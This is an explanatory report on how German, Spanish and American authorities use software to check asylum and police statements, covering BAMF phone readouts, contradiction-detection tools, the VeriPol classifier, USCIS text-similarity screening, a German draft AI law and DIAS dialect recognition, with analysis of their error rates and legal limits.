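The BAMF now reads far fewer phones than it could. In 2025 it read 576, according to the Bundesregierung, and caseworkers requested the release of 330 reports, of which the BAMF evaluated 324. So for 246 phones, or 43%, nobody had asked for the report by the time of the count. About 74,000 first-time applicants that year had no passport, passport substitute or identity card, which makes one phone for every 129 of them. (The 74,000 seem to include children, many of whom would have no phone to hand over.)

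The members of parliament also asked what the evaluations had found. The government did not break down the 2025 cases into confirmed, contradicted and inconclusive. It replied that confirming an identity is as relevant to the procedure as refuting one. A confirmation can indeed help an applicant who has no papers, but without the breakdown, outsiders cannot tell whether the 324 reports mostly helped applicants, mostly counted against them or mostly contained nothing useful. The number of contradictions would also need checking, because it would include false ones from second-hand and shared phones.

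The government describes the findings as supporting indications, but also says they are particularly important in the individual cases that need them. It has not published evidence that they are this important. Missing identity papers are not evidence against an applicant. In 2025, 44.3% of applicants without them received protection, excluding cases that the BAMF closed on formal grounds.

### The judgment of 16 February 2023

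The Afghan woman sued over the phone search and won in the Berlin Administrative Court in 2021. She won again when the BAMF appealed directly to the Federal Administrative Court. The case depended on Section 15a of the Asylum Act, which then allowed the BAMF to evaluate a phone only if this was necessary to establish identity and nationality and no milder means could achieve the same purpose.

The BAMF argued that copying the data was not yet an evaluation, so it could read every phone at registration and consider the legal conditions later, when a caseworker wanted the report. It said any other interpretation would prevent it from clarifying identities quickly, as parliament had wanted.

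Germany's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) held that evaluating a phone's data covers every step, from reading the phone and storing the data to generating and saving the report. The conditions for evaluation must already be met when the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) demands the access code.

The legal conditions for reading the woman's phone were not met. She had handed in a tazkira (an Afghan identity document), a marriage certificate and a certificate from the Afghan embassy in Athens. The BAMF could also compare its registers and ask the interpreter whether anything about her speech stood out. It did both on the day it read the phone, and the interpreter had noticed nothing unusual. But the BAMF had not assessed any of this evidence before it demanded the phone's access code. Because the readout was unlawful, so was the later decision to release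 the report on the phone's data into her file. The court added that, as far as it could see, the BAMF never used the findings to resolve any doubt about her identity.

The judgment still allows phone checks. The court accepted that a phone usually contains plenty of relevant data and that a check can be necessary when there is no valid passport. But it required caseworkers to consult documents, registers and the interpreter first, and to check the phone only if these do not settle the question. This order also makes sense for accuracy, because a caseworker who has already examined the documents has a reason to check the phone and something to compare the result with.

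In March 2022, Britain's High Court found the government's blanket policy of searching migrants and seizing their phones unlawful under both domestic law and the European Convention on Human Rights, as Verfassungsblog (2023) reports.

Tagesspiegel Background's *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (2025) found that, after the court ruled against it, the BAMF was still reading the phones of applicants without passports. The government now says that the caseworker decides in each case, and that the BAMF could implement the judgment with its existing technology and procedures.

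The law itself remains in dispute. In June 2025, more than four years after its original complaint, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) made a further submission to the federal data protection commissioner. It relies on a case about the Austrian police to argue that Section 15a still does not define clearly enough which data the BAMF may collect and what counts as sufficient reason to evaluate them.

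### Police access to phones: the Landeck case

Austrian police found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel, seized the recipient's phone and tried unsuccessfully to unlock it. They had no authorisation from a prosecutor or court, kept no record of the attempts and did not tell the man, who learned of them only during his court case over the seizure. The maximum sentence for the offence was one year. The Court of Justice of the European Union describes the case in its press release *Access by the police to data contained in a mobile telephone* (2024). According to the press release, the Austrian government disputed the account of its law and maintained that the police do need a prosecutor's order.

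In *CG v Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement covers police attempts to access data on a phone, including failed ones. The court considered such access a serious interference with private life, possibly a particularly serious one, because messages, photographs and browsing history can reveal a person's habits, movements and relationships. They can also reveal religion or political opinions, which the police may process only where strictly necessary.

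The court nevertheless refused to limit access to serious crime, since this would let too many other offences go unpunished. Instead it set conditions:

- national law must define the nature or categories of the offences with sufficient precision;
- access must be proportionate in the individual case, considering the seriousness of the offence, the owner's link to it and the relevance of the data;
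- a court or independent administrative body must review the request before any attempt at access, or shortly afterwards if the matter is genuinely urgent;
- the authorities must tell the person the grounds for the authorisation as soon as this no longer endangers the investigation.

The Austrian suspect already knew that the police had his phone, so the court saw no reason to keep the planned attempts to access its data from him. The police should have told him before they tried.

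Landeck's third condition, independent review before a phone is read, would change a good deal if it also applied to asylum offices. In the Afghan woman's case, a BAMF employee qualified to serve as a judge approved the release of the report 13 days after the computer had read the phone. But asylum applications fall under the EU's general data protection regulation instead of the police directive, and the court developed its requirement of prior review for criminal investigations.

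The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte has the stronger argument on clarity, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires clear and precise rules and also binds member states when they apply EU asylum law. It is still open whether an asylum office also needs a judge's permission. One argument for requiring it is that an applicant without papers is not suspected of a crime, and the data on their phone are just as private as those on a suspect's.

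## Comparing a statement with other statements and records

Officers can also check an account against the person's earlier statements and other records. An asylum office may hold a registration form, two interviews and an application from another country. Police may hold a suspect's interview, several witness statements and a list of calls. Officers have long searched such material for contradictions by reading it side by side. Software does this in seconds and can also compare an account with country information, thousands of other people's applications or material on the internet.

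If two passages contradict each other, at least one is false as written, but the officer still has to find out which one and why.

### From two accounts to a flag

A typical program works in four steps:

1. It splits each account into claims that can be true or false on their own. "Soldiers took my brother while I hid at my aunt's" becomes one claim about the brother and one about the speaker. The program also has to work out who "he" is and which day "the next morning" was.
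2. For each claim, it retrieves passages that may concern the same thing from earlier statements, the case file or country reports. A neural network turns every passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives passages with similar meanings similar numbers. The program picks the closest ones.
3. It labels each pair. Two passages agree if one makes the other true or very probably true. They contradict each other if both cannot be true of the same event. Otherwise they are unrelated. A network trained on labelled pairs gives a probability for each label, and a large language model can do the same job from written instructions.
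4. It shows the officer the pairs whose probability of contradiction is above a cut-off, ideally with both passages and their page numbers.

Some of the worst mistakes happen during retrieval, when the program selects which passages to compare. If it misses the relevant passage, it cannot find the contradiction. If the police arrested a man in March and again in July, and the program compares his descriptions of the two arrests, it will report conflicting dates, prisons and guards. Two passages can contradict each other only if they describe the same event, and that is often the hardest thing to establish.

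A program that makes more comparisons also tends to report more false contradictions. If an account contains 50 claims and the program compares each with three passages, it labels 150 pairs. If it wrongly labels 1% of them as contradictions, it reports an average of 1.5 false contradictions per truthful applicant.

A much simpler kind of program compares two texts word for word. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order and highlights everything else. This works well for two versions of a form, but people rarely describe an event twice in the same words, so the program would highlight nearly all the text of two interviews. A language model can ignore the rewording and pick out the few differences that seem important. This makes it more useful, but also gives it more influence over what the officer asks and believes.

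The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk makes the same legal distinction in *Migration, asylum and border control management*. A tool that only highlights verbatim differences can fall outside the strict rules for high-risk systems, but it loses that exemption if it evaluates how significant the differences are or labels them as credibility concerns.

### One morning in two calendars

Suppose an Ethiopian woman describes the arrest of her brother in two interviews, with a different interpreter each time. The English record of the first interview reads:

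> Soldiers came to our house in November 2013, at two o'clock. They took my brother. I was hiding at my aunt's.

The record of the second reads:

> It was November 2020, around eight in the morning. The soldiers arrested my older brother. I had gone to my aunt's house.

A comparison program might produce the labels in the third column.

| First interview | Second interview | Label | Explanation |
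|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2020 | Contradiction | The same year in two calendars |
| Two o'clock | Eight in the morning | Contradiction | The same hour on two clocks |
| "took my brother" | "arrested my older brother" | Agreement | The second version adds a detail |
| "hiding at my aunt's" | "gone to my aunt's house" | Agreement | Both place her at her aunt's |

Both times, she gave the date as the month of Hidar 2013 and the time as two o'clock. The Ethiopian calendar runs seven or eight years behind the Western one, and Hidar 2013 fell in November and December 2020. Ethiopians also count the hours of the day from about six in the morning, so two o'clock is eight in the morning. The first interpreter translated only the name of the month, while the second also converted the year and the hour, so the two translations gave different dates and times.

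If the program also checks country information, it may flag the first date again, because the war in Tigray began in November 2020 and the soldiers' arrival at her door is now recorded as seven years earlier. The officer would then see three flags, all caused by one interpreter's choice.

Current language models have information about the Ethiopian calendar, and a gap of exactly seven years strongly suggests a calendar difference. But a model instructed to list contradictions may list the gap without mentioning this explanation. Developers could instruct it to look for innocent explanations too, and to show the officer the date in the original calendar. Even then, the officer should ask her which calendar she used.

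### How often truthful people contradict themselves

Some contradictions really do come from the person questioned. How much they count against the account depends on how often truthful people produce them.

Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002) interviewed 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia in England for *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*. The refugees already had permission to stay, so they had little reason to invent anything. Each described the same two events, one traumatic and one not, in two interviews. Discrepancies between the accounts were common, especially in peripheral details. Among people with high levels of post-traumatic stress, discrepancies increased with the time between interviews, so a slow asylum procedure can make a truthful account look less credible. The study was small, and it does not show whether liars contradict themselves more, because it did not include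 people with invented stories.

Soldiers' memories change as well. Southwick and colleagues (1997), in *Consistency of memory for combat-related traumatic events in veterans of Operation Desert Storm*, asked 59 American reservists the same 19 questions about their combat experiences one month after they came home and again at two years. The second time, 88% of the reservists changed at least one answer and 61% changed at least two.

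If truthful asylum applicants were as inconsistent as these reservists, a contradiction would be very weak evidence of lying. Even if every liar contradicted himself, a contradiction would multiply the odds that an account is false by only 1 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.14. An officer who started with a 10% suspicion would end with about 11%. The number and kind of contradictions can be more informative. Someone who forgets whether the car was blue or green has a weaker memory of the car, but if an applicant first says that her husband died in prison and later that he drove her to the border, the contradiction needs an explanation.

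The refugee organisation PRO ASYL's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026) makes the same point about asylum interviews, where inconsistencies often result from traumatic experiences of persecution and flight. Shame can also cause them, as when a woman leaves out a rape in her first interview because the interpreter is a man from her home town. A program will detect the omission but not the reason for it.

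Liars may also be consistent. *The Inconsistent Suspect* (Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag, 2014), a review of the research, questions the common belief that inconsistency between statements is a sign of lying. One explanation is that liars often memorise a story and repeat it, whereas truthful people reconstruct the event from memory each time, adding some details and dropping others. A program that scores consistent statements as more credible may therefore favour a rehearsed lie over a truthful account.

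Comparing a statement with independent records has better support, at least in police interviews. In *Strategic use of evidence during police interviews* (Hartwig, Granhag, Strömwall and Kronkvist, 2006), police trainees questioned students about a mock theft. Trainees who had been taught to hold back the evidence at first and ask about it indirectly told liars from truth-tellers 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the other trainees. Guilty students who did not know about the evidence tended to deny things it proved, which innocent students had no reason to do.

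This suggests that police could sensibly use software before an interview to find a payment record or camera image that bears on the suspect's alibi. The officer could then ask for a free account before disclosing the evidence. The experiment supports this way of interviewing, and the software would only do the searching. But the evidence in the experiment did concern the suspect. If the software retrieves a record about somebody else, an innocent suspect's truthful denial will look like a lie.

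### Contradictions and lies as tasks for language models

A contradiction between two passages is in the text itself, so models should get better at finding it as they improve. *ContraDoc* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2024) tested four language models on long documents with known self-contradictions. GPT-4 did best and could outperform people, but it was still unreliable when a contradiction depended on nuance and context. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's models are far stronger.

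Part of the difficulty will remain with any model, because people disagree about what counts as a contradiction. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found that such disagreements often persisted when they collected more judgements or gave the judges more context. If an applicant says that he "lived in Homs until the war" and later mentions a year at university in Damascus, readers will disagree about whether he contradicted himself. A program that outputs a single label doesn't show this disagreement, so it would help to tell the officer how close the call was.

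Detecting a lie from a single text is a different problem, because the text may not contain the information needed. If a truthful and an invented report of a robbery use the same words, no reader can tell them apart from the text alone. A classifier has to rely on statistical differences in style or content, and these may change from one kind of statement to another.

In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (2023), Loconte, Russo and colleagues trained versions of FLAN-T5, a small language model, to tell true statements from false ones. The statements were opinions, memories and plans. The model did well on new statements of a kind it had trained on, but when it was trained on two kinds and tested on the third, its accuracy was close to chance. Larger models might generalise better, but this result shows why a police force should not rely on an accuracy score measured on a different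 kind of text. Volunteers who write a false memory for a study also have far less at stake than a suspect or an asylum applicant.

### VeriPol: six years of scoring robbery reports

Spain's National Police used a text classifier called VeriPol on real complainants' robbery reports. It estimated from a report's wording how likely the report was to be false. It only compared the wording with that of earlier reports and did not check whether the robbery had happened, for example by looking for camera footage.

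The idea came from Miguel Camacho Collados, a police officer who had worked as an inspector in Granada. False robbery reports took up a lot of his colleagues' time there, according to Rodríguez Mega (2019), in *An Algorithm That Can Spot When People Lie to the Police*. Some people, for instance, falsely report that their phone was stolen so they can claim on their insurance. Reporting an invented crime is itself an offence in Spain, so a flag could help make the complainant a suspect.

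Camacho Collados and three researchers trained VeriPol on 1,122 reports from 2015, of which they classed 534 as true and 588 as false. According to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), they simplified the text, sorted the words by type, and discarded words that appeared in less than 1% or more than 99% of the reports. They then used statistical regression to weight the remaining words. The Eticas Foundation says the program considered how the attacker acted, the grammar of the report and the amount of detail.

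Words such as "lawyer", "insurance", "back" and "barely" counted towards a false report, as did repeated mentions of "two hundred". Mentions of buses, number plates and particular makes of phone counted towards a true one. Some of these weights make sense, since a person who invents a robbery may say that the robber came from behind to avoid describing a face. But people who really were robbed may also have been attacked from behind or have insurance.

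The researchers reported that VeriPol was about 91% accurate. In these results, it flagged 5 in 100 true reports as false and missed 11 in 100 false ones, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*. Nobody knew what share of robbery reports were false, so the table applies these error rates to three possible shares.

| Share of false reports | Where the figure comes from | Reports flagged | Flags that would be right |
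|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Official statistics for 2015 | 8% | 43% |
| 52% | The training reports | 49% | 95% |
| 57% | The researchers' estimate | 53% | 96% |

The researchers argued that the official figure was far too low because about four in five robberies remained unsolved. They took their 57% from the police department that was most successful at exposing false reports. This argument is weak, because a robbery can remain unsolved when the robber wore a hood and ran away, and the department with the highest rate of false reports is by definition not typical. The official figure, however, includes only the false reports that police recognised, so it is likely to be too low. The true rate is probably between the two, which leaves a very wide range for the reliability of a flag.

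The labels in the training data are also doubtful. According to AlgorithmWatch, one officer with long interrogation experience reviewed and classified the reports over two years. The accuracy figure therefore measures how often VeriPol's classifications matched his.

In a pilot in Málaga and Murcia in June 2017, complainants ended up admitting to a lie in 83.54% of the reports that VeriPol flagged. This is much better evidence than the laboratory figure, but it has two weaknesses. Officers questioned these people because of the flag, and some truthful complainants may have withdrawn a report or confessed under pressure to get out of the police station. The percentage also covers only flagged reports, so it doesn't measure how many false reports VeriPol missed.

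The police introduced VeriPol across the country in 2018. In 2019 they ran 49,702 complaints through it, and 2,338 (4.7%) led to a case for inventing a crime. No complaint was classified on VeriPol's result alone. A ministry source told AlgorithmWatch that the program flagged about one complaint in 20. This doesn't fit the published error rates, because wrong flags on true reports alone would make up nearly 5% of complaints. Either VeriPol performed differently in police stations, or the source was describing the share of complaints that led to a case.

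VeriPol also analysed reports written by officers rather than the complainants' own words. One officer told AlgorithmWatch that they never transcribe exactly what a person says. Officers' VeriPol training included how to write reports that the software could process. The same victim's report could therefore get a different score depending on which officer wrote it. Another officer said that the word "pocketknife" could be enough for VeriPol to class a report as true. People who know which words matter can easily fool a program like this.

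Use of VeriPol had fallen sharply by 2022, when the police analysed only 3,762 complaints with it and found 511 (13.6%) false. The higher share could mean that officers had begun to use it mainly on reports they already doubted, which would have been the better use. Officers told AlgorithmWatch that many of their colleagues had not received proper training, and Civio reports that the station in Vigo had to stop using the program for lack of training.

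In September 2024, researchers at the University of Valencia criticised the small training sample, the 57% assumption, the lack of a protocol for officers and the failure to allow for regional differences in language. They also found no official data about the program. Civio had asked for technical details in February 2023 and won a ruling from Spain's transparency council, but the Interior Ministry sent only links to press releases.

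The police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024 because, according to the ministry, its results were not valid in court proceedings. The ministry did not say that the program was inaccurate, and it has not published figures that would let others judge its accuracy.

### Copied passages in American asylum applications

Different people's statements are compared to find suspicious similarities rather than contradictions. If two strangers tell the same story in the same words, one may have copied it, or both may have bought it from the same person.

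In August 2022, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides many American asylum claims, announced Asylum Text Analytics, a tool for identifying "plagiarism-based fraud" in applications. Talking Politics Online (2023) traces the plans back to at least 2019.

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes USCIS, publishes an inventory of its AI systems. The immigration company Alma's *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes entry DHS-130, the "Text Analytics Data Science Sentence Similarity Model". The directorate for refugee and asylum cases uses this model to find similar language across the written narratives in applications. Similar passages may point to fraud, a security concern or a risk to public safety. According to Alma's description, the model highlights patterns for officers to review and makes no decisions.

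A sentence similarity model turns each sentence into an embedding and measures the angle between two embeddings. The cosine of that angle is close to 1 when the sentences mean nearly the same thing, even if someone has changed a few words. This method catches light rewording that an exact search would miss, but it also makes innocent matches more likely, because two people who fled the same raid on a village will describe similar things.

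Even a low error rate produces many wrong matches when a program compares a large number of narratives. Comparing 100,000 narratives with one another involves about 5 billion pairs. If the program wrongly matched one pair in a million, it would produce about 5,000 wrong matches.

Even an exact match between statements can have more than one explanation. Applicants who share a lawyer, a translator or a charity's template may share whole paragraphs about conditions in their country. A dishonest adviser may replace a true story with one that has worked before, sometimes without telling a client who can't read English. So a copied passage is better evidence about whoever prepared the form than about the applicant. The officer can test the passage in the interview by asking the applicant to tell the story in their own words.

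A wrong conclusion can seriously harm an applicant. Frankel (2026) writes that USCIS uses AI tools to increase the number of applications it labels as frivolous, and that applicants given this label lose other rights as well as asylum. Under American immigration law, a person who knowingly files a frivolous application after a warning can permanently lose nearly all immigration benefits. This penalty requires knowledge, and text similarity is not evidence of what the applicant knew.

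Critics see the tool as a step towards automated decisions. The campaign group Mijente's *Automating Deportation* (2024) lists it among the systems that help USCIS automate its decisions on applications. In a congressional letter, the Office of Representative Grijalva (2024) objects that the department uses AI of this kind without proper regulation and without notifying the people affected. There is not enough evidence to say how many applicants have lost a case because of a match. An error rate would help establish whether much of the criticism is justified.

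### Germany's draft law on internet comparisons

A German government draft law, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (KIMVG, 2026), would let the BAMF automatically compare details from an asylum application with personal data publicly available on the internet. It would also let other authorities do the same with applications for residence permits.

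A proposed new Section 7b of the Asylum Act sets these conditions:

- the comparison takes place in an individual case and concerns details that matter for the decision;
- there are reasonable doubts about those particular details, based on factual indications;
- the comparison is necessary to resolve the doubts;
- it uses no biometric data, so the BAMF could not search for a face under this section;
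- BAMF staff assess the results themselves and verify them where necessary;
- the BAMF documents the comparison and its result, deletes the collected data once it no longer needs them, and uses them for nothing else.

Public data include social media posts that anyone can see, even if they first have to register or pay. Posts for a restricted circle and private messages may not be used. The government describes the method as a simple comparison that starts from a search term in the case, and it rules out programs that search data for statistical anomalies.

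The government argues that the BAMF often has no earlier data about an applicant and so has nothing to compare the account with. It says software would search faster and more uniformly than caseworkers do by hand. It also cites rising numbers of applications, too few staff and inconsistent practice, and says there is no workable alternative. Welfens, Flesch and Quante (2026), in *Germany's Draft Law on AI in Migration Raises Rights and Bias Concerns*, accept that there are staff shortages but point out that first-time asylum applications fell from about 330,000 in 2023 to roughly 130,000 in 2025.

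The government's examples of a reasonable doubt include a dialect that does not fit the claimed region, a route that conflicts with passport stamps, and an account of persecution that changes substantially during the procedure. Given the research on memory, the last example would cover many truthful applicants. A doubt can also arise because documents or details from a certain place have often proved false in past cases. That is a reason to suspect a group, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that doubts concern an individual's details.

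The bill does not require the initial doubt to come from a person rather than a program. Software could flag a discrepancy between two interviews, and that flag could justify an internet search that turns up further discrepancies. A caseworker who sees both results may treat them as independent evidence, even though the flag prompted the search.

A search by name can easily find the wrong person. Suppose ten men with the same common Afghan name have public profiles, and the applicant is one of them. Without a photograph or another detail to tell them apart, a given profile has a one in ten chance of being his. Different spellings in Latin letters can add candidates or make the search miss the right one. Even the right profile may mislead, because people who fear persecution have good reason to post a false location or praise a government they hate. The German charity Caritas has warned about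 errors in public online data, according to dpa-AFX's *Behörden dürfen KI bei Asylanträgen nutzen*. *Automatisiert ins Risiko* reports concerns about mix-ups and cultural misunderstandings.

The duty to delete the data protects privacy, but it could make mistakes harder to correct. An applicant who wants to prove that a profile belongs to someone else with the same name needs to know which profile the BAMF found. The bill requires a record of the result, and that record would be much more useful if it included the address of the page, the date and a copy of the relevant passage.

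The bill forbids a comparison if it would yield only information about the most intimate part of private life. PRO ASYL objects that this ban would rarely apply, because most real profiles mix intimate and ordinary posts. The government answers that the BAMF must avoid collecting intimate information as far as technically possible and must delete any it obtains.

The bill would go further than the internet comparison by also letting authorities analyse completed cases for patterns and use applicants' personal data to develop and train AI systems. According to the government's explanation, such a system should learn when to grant or refuse an asylum application and how to check the evidence. MiGAZIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Asylverfahren* (2026) reports that experts warned it would repeat the authorities' past mistakes. More data of the same kind would not easily fix this, because past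 decisions are a poor record of who told the truth.

Priebe and Känner (2026) argue in *Lieber schlecht als recht* that the bill fails to deliver the legal certainty and data protection it promises. Reuter (2026) reports in *Dutzende Organisationen warnen vor KI bei Migrationsverfahren* that more than 30 organisations have also asked for changes.

The cabinet adopted the bill on 29 July 2026, and the interior committee of the German parliament, the Bundestag, heard experts on 23 November. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zu KI in der Migrationsverwaltung umstritten* (2026) records views from clear approval to complete rejection. The law professor Matthias Friebe considered the conditions for internet searches quite strict and called the bill only a first step. Franziska Görlitz of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte said that applicants must know whether and how an authority used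 AI, and that the bill does not ensure this. Yana Gospodinova of Caritas saw real potential in specialised AI for migration law, but said that a final human decision is not enough without reliable controls.

Friebe is right that the conditions are stricter than a general power to search, but they limit when a search may start and do little to ensure that its result is correct. The bill sets no maximum error rate and requires no test before use. It only requires an evaluation at least every five years once the systems are running. As of late November 2026, the Bundestag had not passed the bill.

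## Estimating where a person comes from by their speech

Under the German bill, a dialect that does not fit the claimed region could justify an internet search about the applicant. The BAMF already looks for such mismatches with its speech analysis program DIAS (Dialect Identification Assistance System). The caseworker compares the program's result with the country the applicant named.

The BAMF introduced DIAS in 2017 after the case of Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian, according to the Sussex Centre for Migration Research. He gave his asylum interview in French, so he could have been exposed without dialect software. DIAS is meant for a much larger group, namely applicants aged 14 or over who have no valid passport or whose papers the BAMF doubts. In 2024, 49.9% of asylum seekers in Germany had no recognised identity papers, according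 to the German government.

### A two-minute phone call

The recording usually takes place when a person files the application, before the interview. A tutorial for staff, the BAMF's *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), describes most of the procedure:

1. An employee enters the applicant's case number and the extension of an office telephone, and DIAS calls that telephone.
2. An interpreter passes on the instructions. After a tone, the employee hands over the receiver, and the applicant describes a picture in their mother tongue for at least two minutes.
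3. The software measures the sounds, compares them with its models of different dialects and calculates a percentage for each.
4. The employee checks the quality of the recording. If the applicant spoke too briefly or there was too much noise, DIAS marks this in dark red and recommends a new recording.
5. When the employee accepts the result, DIAS sends the report to the applicant's electronic file.

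Under the BAMF's service instructions for asylum cases (*Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*), the caseworker has the speech analysis report while preparing the interview. If the report points to a country other than the one the applicant named, the caseworker must give the applicant a chance to explain.

*Where Are You Really From?* (Juliane Beck, Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes how DIAS calculates its percentages. The software measures how the whole recording differs from average speech and compresses that difference into a short list of numbers, called an i-vector. Recordings of the same dialect tend to have similar i-vectors. DIAS also counts how often particular speech sounds occur, which varies by dialect. For example, the Arabic word for "heart", *qalb*, begins with a catch in the throat in Damascus and Cairo, but with a hard "g" in Baghdad and much of the Gulf. Finally, DIAS analyses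 sentence structure.

In *Einsatz von Akzenterkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2017), an answer to parliament, the German government denied that DIAS used machine learning. This is hard to reconcile with its later answers, which state how many recordings the BAMF used to train each model. Whether DIAS uses machine learning matters legally because the EU's AI Act covers only AI systems.

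### What the percentages mean

A report might give 85% for Gulf Arabic, 10% for Levantine and 5% for Maghrebi. The BAMF has not published the exact calculation, but programs of this kind usually work out how well the recording fits each model and then scale the results so that they add up to 100%:

percentage for a dialect = fit with that dialect ÷ sum of the fits with all modelled dialects

The result therefore depends on which dialects have a model. DIAS has none for Sudanese Arabic. Suppose a Sudanese man's recording has a fit of 6 with the Egyptian model, 3 with the Gulf model and 1 with all the others combined. The calculation gives 60% Egyptian and 30% Gulf. If the BAMF added a Sudanese model and the same recording had a fit of 90 with it, the Egyptian figure would drop to 6%.

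DIAS has a safeguard against this. According to the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2023), the report shows "other language" or "other dialect" if the applicant speaks something outside the models. But the software must first detect that even the best fit is poor, which is difficult when the missing dialect resembles a modelled one. The manufacturer also supplied background models for 19 other languages, such as Turkish and Hindi. These help to identify a Turkish speaker, but none covers another Arabic dialect.

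Even a correct percentage is not the probability that the applicant comes from a particular country. People speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so a Jordanian who claims to be Syrian would probably pass the test.

### Dialect, upbringing and citizenship

People learn a dialect mostly from their family and from other children where they grow up. Asylum law is concerned with the applicant's country of nationality, meaning citizenship, or, if the applicant is stateless, the country where they used to live. To infer citizenship from dialect, the caseworker has to make two assumptions, either of which can be wrong: that the dialect shows where the applicant grew up, and that people who grew up there are citizens of that country.

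| Applicant | Likely result | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian from Deir ez-Zor, in the east | Iraqi | The dialects there are close to those across the border |
| Afghan citizen who grew up in Tehran | Farsi | She learned her Persian among Iranians |
| Stateless Palestinian born in Damascus | Levantine | The result fits Syria, but he has no Syrian citizenship |
| Iraqi Kurd who describes the picture in Arabic | Uncertain | Arabic is his second language |
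| Egyptian with an Iraqi mother, brought up in Cairo and Baghdad | Egyptian and Iraqi | She mixes the two |

People also adapt their speech to the listener. An educated applicant speaking to an official may switch to Standard Arabic. Schools across the Arab world teach it, so it reveals much less than a dialect about where someone grew up.

Beck points out that the BAMF uses DIAS precisely when an applicant's origin is unclear. People from border regions, minorities and people who have lived in several countries are probably overrepresented in that group, and their speech is also the hardest to classify.

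Dari is close enough to Iranian Persian to cause problems in speech as well as in writing. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, the linguist Mark Liberman called drawing sharp lines between spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless". Liberman directs the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which supplied most of the training recordings for DIAS. Pashto is a separate language, so his doubt is most convincing for Dari and Iranian Persian.

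### Languages, tests and cost

DIAS started with Egyptian, Iraqi, Levantine and Gulf Arabic, and the BAMF later added Maghrebi. Dari, Farsi and Pashto followed at the end of July 2022, but the BAMF dropped Pashto in April 2023. It was considering a Kurdish model in 2017, but Kurdish was still not on the list of covered languages in June 2026.

The number of training recordings varies widely by language and dialect. The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2022) gives 6,680 for Levantine Arabic, 1,158 for Iraqi Arabic and 614 for Dari. Pashto had 5,404, so a shortage of recordings is unlikely to explain why support for it ended.

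The next table combines the German federal government's answers to parliament, including *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018). The last column gives the share of recorded results that did not support what the applicant had said.

| Year | Tests | Cost | Did not support the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3,681 (September–November) | €170,715 | not recorded |
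| 2018 | no comparable figure | €953,139 | 18% (September 2017–November 2018) |
| 2019 | about 4,000 (to November) | €1,039,960 | no figure |
| 2020 | 9,923 | €822,810 | 21% |
| 2021 | 15,052 | €831,060 | 22% |
| 2022 | 29,632 | €201,358 (to August) | 22% |
| 2023 | 22,947 (to June) | no figure | 19% |

In 2021 a test cost about €55 on average. The government argues that DIAS has often saved the BAMF from commissioning an expert report, which costs much more.

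### Where the 15% error rate comes from

Critics often cite an error rate of 15%. For example, *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence* (Vallorani, 2026) describes it as the margin of error that the German authorities acknowledge for voice biometrics. The figure applies only to Arabic and is an average across dialects. It is the remainder from the government's recognition rate of 85%, which is the share of test recordings for which DIAS picks the right dialect.

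The government's figures are not entirely consistent. In December 2017 it gave an error rate of about 20%. A year later it reported an average success rate of about 85%, with more than 90% for Levantine. But in 2022 it said that the success rate had been about 80% from 2017 to 2020 and had reached 85% only after the BAMF trained the models in 2021. By November 2023 the rate was 87%. In June 2026, Beck reported that the BAMF was claiming "up to 85%".

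For Dari and Farsi, the rate of correct results was only 73% when the BAMF introduced them in 2022, and for Pashto it was 78%. An Afghan who spoke Dari therefore faced a considerably higher risk of a wrong result than the usual 15%.

The government rejects the term "error rate", arguing that the result is only an indication of origin. This argument is weak because an indication can also be wrong, and the caseworker needs to know how often that happens.

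The BAMF tested its model sensibly in 2018, using several hundred recordings that language experts had checked and that had not been used to build the model. But these were divided among several dialects. If one dialect had 100 recordings, a measured rate of 85% would be compatible with a true rate between about 77% and 91%. Recordings that experts can confidently assign to a dialect are also likely to be easier to classify than those of applicants with mixed backgrounds.

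The tests from 2021 show what an error rate of 15% could mean in practice. DIAS tested 15,052 people that year, and 22.5% of the recorded results did not support the applicant. Suppose this share holds for all the tests, DIAS contradicts 15% of true claims about origin, and it detects 85% of false ones. The number of false claims then follows from the total:

| | People | Contradicted by DIAS |
|---|---|---|
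| True claims | about 13,440 | about 2,020 |
| False claims | about 1,610 | about 1,370 |
| All | 15,052 | about 3,390 |

On these assumptions, about 60% of the results that contradict a person's claim would be for people who had told the truth. The detection rate for false claims is probably lower than 85%, because some people falsely claim to come from a neighbouring country with the same dialect. If it were 50%, slightly more than half of the contradicting results would still be wrong.

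### Why results differ between nationalities

The average error rate of 15% can't apply equally to everyone. In 2021, DIAS failed to support the stated origin of only 4.5% of Moroccans and 7.7% of Algerians. Moroccans rarely receive protection, so few people have a reason to claim Moroccan origin falsely. The error rate for genuine Maghrebi speakers is therefore probably well below 15%.

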